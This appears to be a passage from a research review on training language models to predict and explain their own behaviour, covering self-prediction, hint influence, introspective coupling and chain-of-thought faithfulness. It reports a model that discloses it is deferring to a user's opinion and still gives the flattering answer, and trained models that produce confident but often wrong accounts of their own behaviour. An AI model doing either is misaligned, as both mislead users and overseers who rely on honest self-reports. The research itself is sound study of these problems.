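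Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behaviour from 33 to 49 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, predicted that behaviour with only 37 per cent accuracy. Llama also predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did. More training examples would probably not have closed that gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

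The trained models' predictions also partly reflected how often each model would give different answers, even though the training examples contained only its most likely answer. For example, a model asked for an animal might write "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. The second letter would then be "a" 70 per cent of the time, and the model's predictions of the second letter would partly reflect that percentage.

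Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts the second letter of its answer by silently working out the answer and then picking out the letter, which they call self-simulation. An English speaker does something similar when she predicts her plural of *wug* by saying it under her breath. She may predict it better than an outsider would, but she still doesn't know the rule she used to form it.

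The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Self-simulation would explain these failures on longer answers, because a single forward pass probably can't work out a whole review.

The self-advantage also vanished when Binder and colleagues asked models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would influence a model's answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5 per cent. Both did much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so both had learned something about when these prompts influence Llama's answers.

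### Training on internal measurements

Li and colleagues trained models to describe features, predict the results of activation patching, and predict the effect of removing a hint. For the first task, they took features of Llama 3.1 8B that an automated method had already labelled. They inserted each feature's pattern into a model's input in place of a word and trained the model to write the label.

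On new features, Llama 3.1's descriptions scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to the existing labels, and Qwen3-8B's scored 70. The gap was much larger when the models had to describe Llama 3.1's full activations, which they had not seen in training. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version with very similar activations, described Llama 3.1's features and activations about as well as Llama 3.1 did. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, so a very similar model can share it. Song and colleagues included such models in their test of grammar judgments for this reason.

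The labels were also sometimes wrong. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed 43.5 per cent to poor labels and only about 27 per cent to real mistakes by the trained model. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its label mentioned computing terms, while the trained model correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts. A model can evidently describe some features more accurately than its training labels do, but a researcher who scores it against those labels will count the better descriptions as mistakes.

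In the patching task, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result for itself 64 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for Llama. But Qwen still reached 60 per cent when Li and colleagues trained it without showing it the patched-in activation. Most of its success must have come from the text of the question and from what it had learned about the usual results of patching.

Qwen's advantage was larger for hints than for patching. Qwen correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from its own prompt 83 per cent of the time, while Llama correctly predicted the effect on Qwen 58 per cent of the time. Llama predicted the effect on itself with 64 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for Qwen's predictions about Llama.

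Self-simulation could account for this too. Qwen can predict its answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, while Llama would have to learn from examples which questions Qwen gets wrong. It is unclear why Llama 70B gained nothing from this shortcut in Binder and colleagues' test.

### What if training changes the behaviour?

Li and colleagues trained a copy of a model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. Training a model to explain itself is harder, because the training can also change the behaviour it has to explain. The correct answers in its training data may then no longer describe how it behaves.

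Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when a model's behaviour changes during training and the training labels no longer describe it. Suppose Qwen3-8B originally answers A when the prompt contains "Hint: A" and B when it does not. The training label is therefore that removing the hint would change the answer to B. During training, Qwen stops following the hint and answers B either way. If it had only memorised the label, its explanation would still be that removing the hint changes its answer.

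Guo and colleagues found that the trained model's explanations usually described its new behaviour, although the labels still described the old one. They call this introspective coupling. It appeared when they trained the model to minimise:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

Drift measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved, and λ sets how heavily training penalises this. With λ at 1, the model still drifted a little. On new questions where its old and current behaviour called for different explanations, its explanation matched the current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63 per cent for refusals of requests. With λ at 0, the model drifted further, and its explanations matched the original model's behaviour better than its own current behaviour.

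Guo and colleagues propose that coupling depends on most of the labels matching the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70 per cent of the labels were right. At 60 per cent or below, the explanations became poor. The model stayed about equally close to its original behaviour across these tests, so the difference seems to have come from how well the labels matched its current behaviour.

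When most of the labels fit, the model may do best by reusing the computation that produces its answers, so its explanations would change along with the answers. Activation patching supports this. Across different places in the model, a patch's effect on the answer and its effect on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model with λ at 0.

But 70 per cent is not a general threshold. Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on labels that described Llama's behaviour. These matched Qwen's original labels only 53 per cent of the time, yet Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour best, though their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. Random errors may do more damage than the patterned errors in another model's labels. An experiment with different learning rates also produced evidence against the hypothesis, and Guo and colleagues call their account incomplete.

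Explanations and behaviour could also come to match because training on explanations changed the model's behaviour. Another experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions about invented things, without showing it any explanations of those answers. It later explained its behaviour on these questions correctly 90.5 per cent of the time. A version that had never seen the questions could predict this behaviour only at chance. The model's explanations therefore matched behaviour it had learned from other training data.

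Binder and colleagues had found a weaker version of this effect. They changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, then asked it to predict how it would respond. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 22 per cent.

Each of Guo and colleagues' models learned to explain only one kind of influence, and the question specified which influence to consider. The method also requires the model's behaviour to vary. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request, the correct label is almost always that the refusal would not change, and the model can learn to repeat that answer.

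### Beyond planted hints

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the reasoning that a model writes before answering. When the prompt contains a hint, a second model reads this reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the hint. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct predictions. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to admit the hint's influence, and the new version becomes a training example if it leads to a correct prediction.

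In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b called the matter minor and agreed with the user. After training, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but would "adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave the answer the user wanted, because the training rewards disclosing an influence and does not penalise following it.

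On one set of logic questions, the second model could detect 87 per cent of influenced answers, up from 12 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Hase and Potts combine detection and false alarms into a single score, which rose by about 35 points in their main hint tests. Simply asking the models to be faithful helped much less.

The gains were much smaller for ordinary changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", where the second model's predictions improved by about 2 percentage points. On two of the four main sets of questions, even this gain came from the trained model's answers becoming more predictable, and its reasoning added nothing. Training on hints did not carry over to ordinary changes, or the other way round. Training on hints also helped little with hints against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. The score for those rose from 53 to 57,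 compared with a rise from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an option.

Those models may have learned a narrow habit of mentioning advice they had followed. *Would this change your answer?* therefore trained models on the more varied behaviour that its CHIVE pipeline finds in ordinary conversations. The model sees one of its own conversations and a proposed edit to the prompt, and predicts, yes or no, whether the edit would change a particular behaviour. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 such questions, based on investigations by Claude Opus. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, trained on investigations it had carried out on itself, so it couldn't simply be learning from a more capable investigator.

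Both models improved on new conversations, including some from a different source, and on hint tests that the training had not covered. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always reported that a hint had changed its answer, whether or not it had. After training, it recognised 82 per cent of the cases in which a user's opinion had swayed its moral judgment, with a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent. With multiple-choice hints, it recognised 83 per cent, but its false-alarm rate was 53 per cent. The larger model rarely raised false alarms but missed most cases.

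The CHIVE researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical questions about Qwen, and also trained both on questions about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model's behaviour, did about as well as the trained models just by reading the conversations.

### Training the model to say why

A yes-or-no question already contains a possible cause. It would be more useful if a model, when asked why it did something, could name a cause that nobody had suspected. The CHIVE researchers tried to train this ability too, using the reports from their investigations. Each report listed the causes of a behaviour, the experiments that supported them and the explanations that the experiments had ruled out.

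After training, the larger model's accuracy in identifying whether a hint had caused its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but Qwen3-8B's did not improve. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never attributed its judgment to the user's opinion. Afterwards it did so in 84 per cent of cases where the opinion had changed its judgment and in 82 per cent of cases where it had not.

Reading the trained models' explanations of ordinary behaviour improved weaker observers' predictions but made the strongest observers' predictions worse. The explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the behaviour were often wrong. The models had learned from reports that cited real experiments, but a model writing a new report has not run any. It may have learned what a well-supported explanation looks like without learning to find the cause, which is the problem that counterfactual tests were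 supposed to avoid.

CHIVE suggests that its tests may understate what the models learned. In a rougher check limited to behaviours with one clear trigger, the trained models named the trigger more often than before training. But the training data and the check came from the same pipeline, so the paper treats this result as preliminary.

### Self-access or a theory of one's habits?

Labov's builder, Jack Greenberg, denied using *anymore* to mean "nowadays". From enough recordings of himself, he could have learned to say correctly that he used it. He could even have studied grammar and worked out which of his sentences allowed it. But anyone else could have learned as much from the same recordings, and his description would have become outdated if he had later dropped the habit.

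Training could give a model this kind of learned theory about itself. The CHIVE results fit this reading well, as does Binder and colleagues' result for hints, because an outsider with the same examples did equally well. Training could instead teach a model to draw on its own computation when it describes itself. This reading fits the letter-prediction task better, and it would explain why Guo and colleagues' models could describe behaviour that had changed since the labels were made.

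Both readings can be right, for different tasks. A model may be able to use its own computation when it has to predict a short answer, such as a letter or a multiple-choice option. Predicting how an edit would affect a long reply is harder in a forward pass, so the model may have to rely on what it has learned about itself. The CHIVE researchers mention two other possibilities. The self-advantage may be fragile, or it may appear on varied tasks only with more training, after the model has learned how it usually behaves.

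They also tried a penalty on drift, as Guo and colleagues had. The penalty kept Qwen3-8B's behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions, which is what we would expect if the model was relying on a learned theory.

A learned theory can still help users recognise that the model tends to give in to stated opinions, or decide which edit to test first. Plunkett and colleagues found that training models to report some preferences improved their reports of others. If a separate model can learn the theory equally well, developers can also use it to give the explanations, without changing the model they want to understand.

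Such a theory should be least reliable where the training examples are a poor guide, such as for an unusual prompt or after an update changes the model's habits. It should also do badly where a small difference in the prompt changes the answer, because you can't tell from a model's general tendency to follow hints whether it followed a particular one.

Neither a learned theory nor self-simulation would show a model how it computes an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 when adding, and counterfactual tests cannot show that this is false, so they could not teach it to describe its addition correctly. Training would need internal measurements of how Haiku adds, and if researchers misinterpreted those measurements, the mistake could end up in Haiku's explanation.
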